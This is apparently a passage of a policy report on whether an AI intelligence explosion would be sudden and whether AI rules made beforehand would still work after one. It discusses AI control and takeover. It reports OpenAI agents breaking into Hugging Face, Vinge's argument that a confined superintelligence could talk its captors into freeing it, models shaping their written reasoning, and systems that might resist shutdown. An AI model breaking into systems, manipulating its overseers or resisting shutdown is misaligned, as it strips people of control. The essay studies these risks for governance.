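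Both could be right, because commissioners can be sincere and well informed while answering a question that someone else has framed. A better test of a panel's influence is whether it changed its convener's mind. California's working group has a reasonable claim to have done so, because Newsom vetoed one safety bill and signed another a year later. But the second bill's requirements were much lighter, and Newsom might have signed a similar bill without the group's report.

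A panel that only confirms a government's plans may still be useful, because it can turn a vague intention into a text that a legislature can vote on and give both parties an excuse to support it. It is much less useful as a source of warnings, since whoever convenes it can prevent an unwelcome answer by choosing the members and the question.

### What the record says about an unprecedented change

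The AAAI panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, and none has in the 17 years since. This is weak evidence about the future. If the chance of an explosion had been 5% every year, there would have been a 42% chance (0.95¹⁷) of 17 years without one. If it had been 1%, the chance would have been 84%. The absence of an explosion so far can't show which rate is right, though governments ought to prepare quite differently for each. The early years are also weaker evidence than the later ones, because AI in 2009 was of little help in designing better AI.

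The 2009 and 2021 panels underestimated general-purpose AI, but this does not show that a sudden transition is likely, because forecasters can underestimate steady progress too. Their record is mainly evidence against confident claims about what AI will not do over the next decade or two, including claims that governments have decades to prepare.

The delays are more informative, but they all come from ordinary times. A shock might shorten them, as one did for the Patriot Act, or lengthen them if officials couldn't agree on what had happened or if the event had also disrupted the government. Even in the fastest case in the table, a year passed between the panel's mandate and the law, although a bill was already under way and there was no emergency to distract anyone.

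## Whether the transition would be sudden

A sudden change in what AI can do need not bring a sudden change in how people live and work. Most people who expect a sudden change in capability think AI will speed up AI research. Sceptics answer that research needs chips and experiments as well as intelligence, and many add that society would take decades to adopt even a very capable system.

### How AI research could speed itself up

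Better software lets the same chips do more. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers race to train a small language model to a set level of performance on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. In the modern version of Good's argument, AI systems would make such improvements themselves, and each improvement would also make those systems better researchers or allow more of them to run.

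In a simple model, whether the transition is sudden depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous doubling. If AI does all the research, and research effort grows in step with software efficiency, the work also goes twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the previous one.

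If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 40 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 53 years |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1. When r is below 1, progress slows even though AI is doing all the work, because the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the researchers improve.

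In 2025 researchers at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to very capable AI, estimated in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that r was between about 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They thought there was roughly a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

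The range includes both acceleration and slowdown. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in it on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is about 58%. One commenter worried that the paper's formality would make readers think its estimates constrain the forecast more than they do. That worry seems right, because the estimates are a good reason to take acceleration seriously but can't rule out a slowdown.

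The starting speed also matters. With r at its middle value of 1.2, ten doublings would take more than six years if the first took 12 months, which would be a gradual change. But a laboratory that replaced a few hundred human researchers with a far larger number of AI ones might need only three months for the first doubling. Even with r at 0.7, the first three doublings would then take about 3, 4 and 5.4 months, so software would become eight times as efficient in roughly a year before progress tailed off. This would seem sudden to everyone outside the laboratory, even though it wasn't a runaway process.

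### What the feedback model leaves out

The model treats research effort as the only input, although AI research also needs chips and time for experiments. It also keeps r constant. With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit inside 41 months, which is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. Nobody knows how much more efficient software can get before it reaches a limit.

Some of the omissions make the model's estimates too cautious. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops: AI could improve AI software, design better chips, and eventually help build and run the factories that make them. The last two loops would be slower to start, because a chip factory takes years to build, but they could keep progress going after software improvements had run out.

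The model also assumes AI does all the research from the start, while in reality AI takes over gradually. Research speeds up each time AI takes over another part of the work, whatever the value of r. An observed speed-up is therefore weak evidence that the loop will sustain itself.

### How often other technologies have jumped

Past technological trends can help show whether abrupt progress is plausible. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a study of 37 such trends by the research group AI Impacts. For each trend, the researchers extended past progress along a straight line or an exponential curve. They then measured the size of a new record in years of progress at the previous rate.

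They found ten events that abruptly and clearly added more progress than another century would have brought, and five that clearly added between 10 and 100 years' worth. Another 48 events departed from the expected trend by at least 10 years, but the earlier data was too sparse or noisy for the departures to be clearly remarkable. Grace warns that much of the data is somewhat unreliable and that the method involves many judgments, but would be surprised if the list of clear jumps gained or lost more than three entries.

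These counts don't give the odds of a jump in AI. The researchers were looking for jumps and offered bounties to people who suggested examples, so their sample probably contains more jumps than a random set of technologies would. The individual cases are more useful because they show several ways a jump can happen.

Nuclear weapons came from a new physical phenomenon and an enormous budget. Before then, the best explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve from half the strength of TNT to twice it. An early nuclear bomb was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, weight for weight, an improvement that would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old rate. For AI, the equivalent would be a new method that worked far better than anything before it.

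The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liners. Planes had been improving since 1903, but their speed didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until they had enough range to make the trip. The record therefore jumped, although anyone tracking the range of planes would have had years of warning.

For AI research, the most relevant case of sudden change may be agents becoming reliable enough to finish whole projects. An agent that gets stuck halfway through a project needs a person's help, so its progress depends on how fast that person works. If agents could finish projects without help, their speed advantage over people would suddenly matter much more.

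The SS *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along an even steeper, accelerating curve, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. So whether something counts as a jump depends partly on which trend people thought they were on. Although the engineering advance was abrupt, it had little effect on how people travelled. The ship was a commercial failure, its holds were never full, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

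### What the measurements show so far

AI progress has sped up, but nothing in the public data looks like the sudden jump that came with nuclear weapons. The United Nations panel reports that the time horizon of the best AI agents doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since. An index combining about 40 tests rose 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and has risen 15.3 points a year since.

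Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* says the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. AI was doing little AI research in 2024, so the feedback loop probably wasn't the cause. The data look more like a switch from one steady rate to a faster one. That is still worrying for anyone planning around the old rate, because a single change of method made it obsolete.

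Time horizons are also hard to measure for the most capable models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR, the non-profit that produces them, estimated a time horizon of 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 six months later. But METR's confidence interval for the later model ran from 5 hours to 66. The doubling time between the two models would have been about eight months if the true figure was 5 hours, and about six weeks if it was 66. The later model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability.

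A time horizon is also a poor measure of reliability. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figure would matter more to somebody who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

### Inside the laboratories

The most direct evidence about the feedback loop comes from companies measuring their own research. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

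Success rates vary greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Part of the overall rise may come from researchers learning which tasks are worth handing over, rather than from agents improving.

People still come up with most of the important ideas. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind its two latest models. Some pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with important insights. Another thought they were still better than AI at judging which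 ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

Anthropic's figures suggest a larger effect. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain. On these numbers, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

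METR also found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that fully recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, may be less than a year away. METR itself said it was not confident in its conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review. The index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to do best. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

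Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgment about what they most want to check.

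The METR review is the best evidence so far that AI is already speeding up AI research. It doesn't show that r is above 1, because giving a company's staff much better tools would produce a one-time speedup whatever the value of r.

### Chips, experiments and waiting

Sceptics of a sudden transition can use the same data. Anthropic employees guessed in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. If the guesses were right, one explanation would be that AI made about half of the work that sets the company's pace 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged. In that case, making the first half infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.9 to about 2.1. A much larger speed-up would depend on whether AI could take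 over the other half.

Some of the remaining research time is spent waiting for chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will become the important bottlenecks, and that compute may limit progress more as other obstacles disappear. If a study takes one week to plan and three weeks to run, an AI that plans it instantly shortens the total from four weeks to three. A thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips could propose a thousand experiments but would still have to queue to run them.

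OpenAI's progress fits this view better than Anthropic's does. Between May and October 2026, the amount of work agents did for each OpenAI researcher grew about 11-fold. Yet on OpenAI's own version of the test index, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. The comparison is rough because much of the period came before agents were heavily used, and better research takes time to show up in a finished model.

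In a survey, OpenAI's researchers also said how much they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is a large gain from one tool but far from an explosion.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to test whether agents could make original improvements. It gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, while two older models made no improvements that held up when checked. People spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, by METR's very rough estimate, and the agents were cheaper only for budgets of up to $3,300. The agents started from a highly optimised version, so the remaining improvements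 were hard to find. Newer models may well do better.

Progress could still accelerate despite the limited supply of chips. AI researchers could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small tests. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments, so waits for computing time would shorten as the research progressed. The limit on chips is therefore a strong argument against a jump within days or weeks, since some physical experiments have to finish, but a much weaker one against a decade of progress in a year or two.

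People can also slow the loop deliberately. After OpenAI's agents broke into other systems in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its most capable class of model, and the chips it devoted to that class fell by a further 59% in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction, so restricting one model may not slow a company's research much overall.

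### From the laboratory to everyone else

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument against a sudden transformation would apply even if AI capabilities jumped. They treat the invention of a new AI method, the development of products that use it, the first adoption of those products, and their spread through the economy as separate stages, each with its own pace. A laboratory can invent a method in a month, but before using it a hospital has to test it on its own patients, retrain staff, change its records system and decide who is liable for mistakes. Most of those steps wouldn't speed up in proportion to improvements in the underlying model.

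Their favourite precedent is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took decades. The United Nations panel makes the same comparison and adds computers, which did little for measured productivity in the 1980s and raised it only after firms had rebuilt their processes around them.

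They think adoption will be slower still in medicine, transport and other dangerous fields, because people rightly demand evidence of safety, and some of that evidence comes only from real-world use. A developer can't get ten years of road-accident data in a month by making the car more intelligent. The slow spread of driverless cars after the confident forecasts of 2016 supports this.

Evidence from current workplaces mostly supports it too. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes that Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that would take a skilled person about 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure, while companies still hesitated to hand work over. They have good reason to hesitate, because a firm that lets an agent handle its accounts needs to know how often the agent fails and who pays when it does, and the firm can't learn either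 from a higher test score.

The argument has some gaps. Software spreads faster than motors did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to the United Nations panel, whereas electricity took decades to reach most households. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a business. But the panel also points out that AI allows new firms to enter the market. A firm that starts with AI has nothing to reorganise. If such firms were much cheaper than established ones, they could replace an industry's existing companies, perhaps within a few years.

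AI laboratories matter most for the feedback loop, and they are also the fastest adopters. They have expert staff, need no regulator's approval to use their own agents for research, and gain directly from every improvement. OpenAI's 11-fold increase in agent work took five months. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks therefore does little to slow progress in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it doesn't hold back attackers either.

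The argument that the transition would be gradual is most convincing about jobs, productivity and public services, where a sudden change would need millions of people to alter what they do. It is least convincing about cyberattacks, weapons research or a loss of control, where a single laboratory or criminal group could cause major change by itself.

### What to watch for

Some future observations would help to settle the dispute:

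| What to measure | Would suggest a sudden change | Would suggest a gradual one |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling of software efficiency, while AI's share of the research stays about the same | Keeps getting shorter | Stays level or gets longer |
| A laboratory's progress when its supply of chips stops growing | Continues at nearly the same pace | Slows sharply |
| Where the main ideas in new models come from | Mostly agents | Mostly people |
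| Agents' success on whole research projects | Rises quickly from under half to nearly all | Rises slowly, well behind test scores |
| How businesses use AI | New firms run largely by AI take over markets within a year or two | Established firms automate a few tasks at a time |

The first four rows concern capability and the last concerns society. The first row is probably the most informative, because it distinguishes a self-sustaining loop from a one-off gain, but it is hard to measure while AI's share of the work keeps rising, as it is now. Researchers could measure it more accurately by comparing periods in which a laboratory used the same agents throughout, though such periods may be short.

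Outsiders can see very little of the first three. OpenAI says AI companies should be required to track and publicly report how much AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI has begun to do this, but it chooses what to measure. Signs of change in society are easier to see but arrive late. Governments publish productivity figures months after the work is done, and a new company can win many customers before anyone recognises a pattern.

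## Whether policies made beforehand would still work after a sudden transition

If AI went from helping researchers to far surpassing them within a few weeks, governments would have only the policies already in place, written by people who had never seen such conditions. Some of those policies would fail because officials acted too slowly or measured the wrong thing, which better drafting could prevent. A worse possibility is that nobody could enforce any policy.

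### Vinge's argument

Vernor Vinge, the novelist who later commented on the AAAI panel's report, wrote the classic statement of the problem for a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

The argument is about the speed of problem solving. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which tests changes on living creatures over generations. People can imagine what would happen and drop a bad idea without acting on it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman intelligence would run such simulations much faster still, which could set off Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge called the result a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new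 reality rules".

This matters for government because every policy relies on a prediction about how people will respond. A fine for polluting a river deters factory owners only if they care about money and can't easily hide a pipe. If AI changed who made the decisions, what they wanted and what they could hide, officials would no longer know what a fine would do. Vinge had noticed the same difficulty among fiction writers, who ran into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully.

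The argument is convincing about a superior mind's detailed choices, but less convincing about everything else. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, but can predict who will win and knows that neither player will move a bishop along a row. A superintelligent system would presumably still need chips and electricity, at least at first. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated with Vinge on an email list whether people could understand such minds, and nobody has settled the question.

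Vinge thought people could influence the transition. He compared it to an avalanche, which something small can set off, and wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", though the right push might not be obvious. Much of the argument therefore doesn't apply to a policy that has its effect before the transition, even if the policy would be useless afterwards.

### Reviews that finish too late

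The United Nations panel puts the doubling time for the length of tasks AI agents can complete at 4.6 months, which gives a rough idea of how quickly advice goes out of date. The Super Intelligence Force has what Gold calls a "short 120-day window", or about 3.9 months. At the panel's rate, agents will be able to do tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(3.9/4.6)) by the end of that window.

| Delay | Growth in task length at the current pace | Growth if progress were twice as fast |
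|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 120 days | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 1 year | 6-fold | 37-fold |
| 2 years | 37-fold | about 1,400-fold |

Even with no jump (the middle column), if agents could do 12 hours of skilled work when a legislature took up a bill, they could do about 11 weeks of it when the law took effect two years later.

Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that progress might become 2, 5, 10 or even 20 times as fast once AI does nearly all the work of developing its successors. At 10 times the current pace, task length would double every two weeks and grow almost 400-fold during a 120-day review. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, calls the underlying measurement "extremely noisy", so the 400-fold figure is only a rough estimate. But even if growth were 50-fold, the review would describe systems that companies had long since replaced.

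Some proposed safeguards would also expire before a review ended. Anthropic wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A 90-day wait would end a month before a 120-day review that began the same day, so it would help only if the reviewers already had their tests ready.

The time it takes to make policy is an argument for making it beforehand, since a rule already in force needs no drafting or votes. Many rules also don't depend on what AI can do, such as NSCAI's proposal that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Advice goes out of date when it relies on a claim about AI's abilities, such as the 2016 AI100 panel's observation that no general-purpose AI existed.

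Even a rule made beforehand can be slow to apply, because officials need evidence and companies have a right to appeal. In November 2026 a California state report recommended letting officials halt a model when there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect immediately and a court would review it later, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature hasn't yet acted on the recommendation.

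Such an order would be fast enough for a transition that took weeks, if somebody had the evidence. Vinge used the extreme illustration of a mind that thought a million times faster than a person. It would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds, so no rule that waits for a person to decide could keep up with it.

### Numbers that stop tracking danger

California's 2025 safety law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold now looks badly chosen, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computing power, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that many used far less.

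The models fall below the threshold even with the later stages of training counted, according to an Anthropic co-founder's clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves open the possibility that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded it. If so, the law could still apply to Anthropic because of its largest models, but a rule applied model by model would miss some of the most capable ones.

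All of this happened during fairly steady growth. The threshold would work less well in a sudden transition, because an intelligence explosion in software would greatly increase capability with the same computing power. The count of operations would barely change while the danger grew, so the rule would fail when a government most needed it.

In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws in several countries assumed developers would get more capable AI by scaling up pretraining. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as reasoning models.

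OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using a different measure, pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text before any later training. He proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on this measure and not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thought pretraining loss was much better than counting operations, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

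But loss misses whatever a model learns afterwards. IT之家 gives Kaplan's comparison of loss with an index of capability for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

If laboratories had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit, while o3, the most capable of the four, would have stayed within it. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach an agent to chase a score instead of doing what people want.

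One reply is to base policy on a better number. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues for restricting the computing power that a company uses for research. Tadepalli borrows a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is computing power for experiments. If both grow tenfold, progress is 10 times as fast. If a law freezes C while AI multiplies L by 10, progress is about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). With 100 times the labour, it is about 13 times as fast. So if the exponents stayed the same, a freeze would slow a laboratory considerably but not stop it. The exponents might change, though, because they were estimated from research done mostly by humans.

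More generally, a policy can name the danger itself. A rule such as "No model may help an untrained person make a biological weapon" would mean the same thing after a sudden transition, because it doesn't mention operations or loss. Officials would still need a reliable test, and tests have their own problems, but they would at least be testing for the danger itself. The failure of the 10²⁶ threshold is therefore strong evidence against fixing one number in law for years, but it hardly counts against making policy in advance.

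### Models that outsiders can't see

A government can't apply a rule to a system it doesn't know about. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, which had come out only that month.

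People who can't see the latest models can also miss a change in the trend. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are charted too. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, by her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders would have had little chance of noticing this without METR's investigation.

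Outsiders find it just as hard to tell whether a company has slowed down. Anthropic says it postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, points out that nobody outside had seen the original schedule. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

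Even a widely known incident can fall outside the rules. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold in its safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Lawmakers can revise a law that misses its first serious case, but in a sudden transition they might not have time.

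The reply is that the information exists and outsiders can understand it if companies give them access. METR's access included test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, according to Anthropic's account, which ETV Bharat reproduces. Anthropic invited METR in, but a law could require such access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make companies assess risks before they use a new model internally, and to place outside experts inside the companies with the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

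The experts would need to be working inside the company before the transition. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks with the company's cooperation, and a team starting from scratch in an emergency would probably take longer. Even if the experts saw everything the company saw, they might still misjudge the model. IT之家 reports that Kaplan conceded that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when asked to.

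The visibility problem defeats rules that take effect when a company releases a model. It is much less serious for rules that give inspectors ongoing access, unless the model deceives both the company and the inspectors.

### Who could still make anyone obey

After a sudden transition, the power to enforce rules might pass to whichever company or state had the best AI systems, or to the systems themselves.

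Power could pass to a company without any threat or change in the law. Suppose only one company's AI can find flaws in computer networks faster than attackers can use them, and the government comes to depend on it to protect hospitals and the electricity grid. A governor with an emergency power could still order the model shut down, but that would leave the hospitals and the grid defenceless, so the governor would probably not do it. Fines would not help either if the company had become richer than most countries.

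Control could pass to the systems in a similar way, through a series of reasonable decisions. A bank might let agents block suspicious payments because people are too slow. An army might let agents manage its defences because the other side has done so. Each organisation could take back control, but it would fall behind any rival that didn't. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, expects this pressure to be strong, and thinks that once somebody builds a superintelligence, every known alternative to handing over control looks worse in some respect. Many people say they oppose a handover, but Mowshowitz argues that opposing one does not amount to a plan.

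Vinge thought people couldn't keep control of a superhuman system by confining it. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over what felt like years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that led the masters to open the door. He also doubted that developers could build safety rules into the system, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the unrestricted version.

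That last claim looks too strong today. Companies restrict their commercial models and still sell them widely, partly because customers don't want a product that might do something terrible in their name. A law that applied to every competitor would also remove much of the disadvantage of being careful. The argument about confinement is harder to answer, because it holds if even one person takes the advice.

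Those who think enforcement is still possible argue that power wouldn't shift all at once. A laboratory whose AI made a breakthrough would still depend the next day on an electricity company, a landlord, several thousand employees and a supply of chips. A short timetable also makes it harder for AI companies to escape laws by relocating. Wiblin argues that they couldn't move all their researchers out of California within a few months.

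The experts who advised Governor Newsom in autumn 2026 want developers of large systems to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These tests would be valuable, and some companies might fail them. But shutting down this year's model is only modest evidence that a developer could shut down a far more capable one, which might have reasons to resist and better ways of doing so.

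If AI systems did hold the power, any rules people wrote would work only if the systems chose to follow them. The outcome would depend on what people had done earlier, such as how they trained the systems.

### Aims that no longer fit the world

A policy could survive all of that and still have the wrong goal. Many laws protect an arrangement because it has usually served some deeper purpose. For example, a government might subsidize companies to keep workers because jobs give people an income, something to do and some bargaining power over the rich. If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply, the subsidy might preserve the jobs but little of the bargaining power, because employers wouldn't need the work.

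The aim of a national lead in AI could also become obsolete. It makes sense while governments control the technology, but if nobody controlled it, the country that had won the race would have gained very little.

Vinge took this doubt further than policy discussions usually do. He thought the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". He thought that frame assumes separate minds that stay more or less the same and communicate slowly. Minds that could copy themselves, merge, and share thoughts directly wouldn't fit that assumption. For example, "one person, one vote" is a clear rule when people can't duplicate themselves. But if AI systems deserved a vote, one that could make a million copies of itself overnight could use their votes to win elections.

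People already disagree about whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Mowshowitz describes a proposal from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, to remove any features that might give AIs a claim to rights, and considers it a terrible mistake. Most existing policy treats AI as a product, which may be correct, but a sudden transition would be a bad time to discover that it isn't.

The best reply distinguishes a policy's purpose from the arrangement that currently serves it. People would presumably still want to stay alive, have enough to live on and have some say in what happened to them. Vinge himself expected some ethics to carry over. He mentions a rule he attributes to I. J. Good, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors," which would make sense between very unequal minds. He also thought much of what people value, including knowledge and memory,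 need never be lost.

Some outcomes would make it impossible to choose the right long-term aims, and people can recognize those outcomes without knowing what the right aims are. If a government prevents an irreversible loss of control, people can still change their minds later. This won't satisfy someone who thinks humanity ought to hand the future to AI, but it is acceptable to almost everyone else, including people who disagree about jobs, markets and the rights of machines.

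### How far each doubt reaches

| Doubt | Policies it would defeat | Policies it would spare |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Those that need a new law or a long review once the change has begun | Duties and emergency powers already in force |
| Quantities | Those that depend on one fixed number | Those that name a harm or an ability directly |
| Visibility | Those that begin when a company releases a model | Those that put inspectors inside companies beforehand |
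| Enforcement, if a company or state gains the power | Those that rely on fines or lawsuits | Those that control chips, electricity or access while the government still can |
| Enforcement, if AI systems gain the power | All that have to operate afterwards | Only the lasting effects of earlier choices |
| Aims | Those that protect a particular arrangement | Those that keep people able to choose again |

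Only the loss of power to AI systems would defeat every kind of policy that has to operate after the transition. An extremely fast transition would defeat almost as many, because any policy that needs a person's decision would fail. The doubts about quantities and visibility apply mainly to detailed rules. The doubt about aims does too, unless Vinge's most radical version of it is right.

A policy has to survive all five doubts, however. Inspectors with good access are no use if they report too late or if nobody obeys them. If a policy had an 80% chance of surviving each doubt, and the doubts were independent, it would have only a 33% chance of surviving them all (0.8⁵). They probably aren't independent, because a transition fast enough to finish before a review does would also be hard to see. That would make the overall chance higher than 33%, but a policy that failed in one way would often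 fail in several.

### Preventing the transition

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers using anything like present methods couldn't choose a superintelligence's goals, and that people couldn't stop it from pursuing goals that conflicted with human survival. If so, no rule for the period after it was built could help. They conclude that governments should agree to stop anyone from building it.

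This conclusion depends on P, the chance that governments prevent the transition, and g, the chance that things go well if it happens anyway. The overall chance of a good outcome is P + (1 − P)g. With invented values of 60% for P and 10% for g, raising P by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to the total, and raising g by one point adds 0.4. If both increases take the same effort, prevention is the better use of it, but preparation still helps. Preparation is useless only if g is zero and nothing can raise it, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

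Amodei rejects that premise. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that the size of the risks is "something we could change with our actions" and that the right choices can make them very small. Mowshowitz replies that careful engineering solves most problems with today's systems, but he doubts that Anthropic's precautions are anywhere near enough for superintelligence. Neither side has an example of a superintelligence that turned out well or badly, so a government would be unwise to rely entirely on g being zero or on g being high.

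Most of the same doubts apply to prevention, since it is also a policy made in advance. Wiblin thinks that measures to delay or slow recursive self-improvement need to be in place within three to nine months. An agreement also needs a quantity that inspectors can measure, and backslashN argues that Anthropic's figures undermine any treaty that relies on monitoring large clusters of chips. One proposal would have let researchers publish better training methods because it assumed that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to exploit those methods too. A treaty would probably have to restrict research on training methods as well, which is much harder to check.

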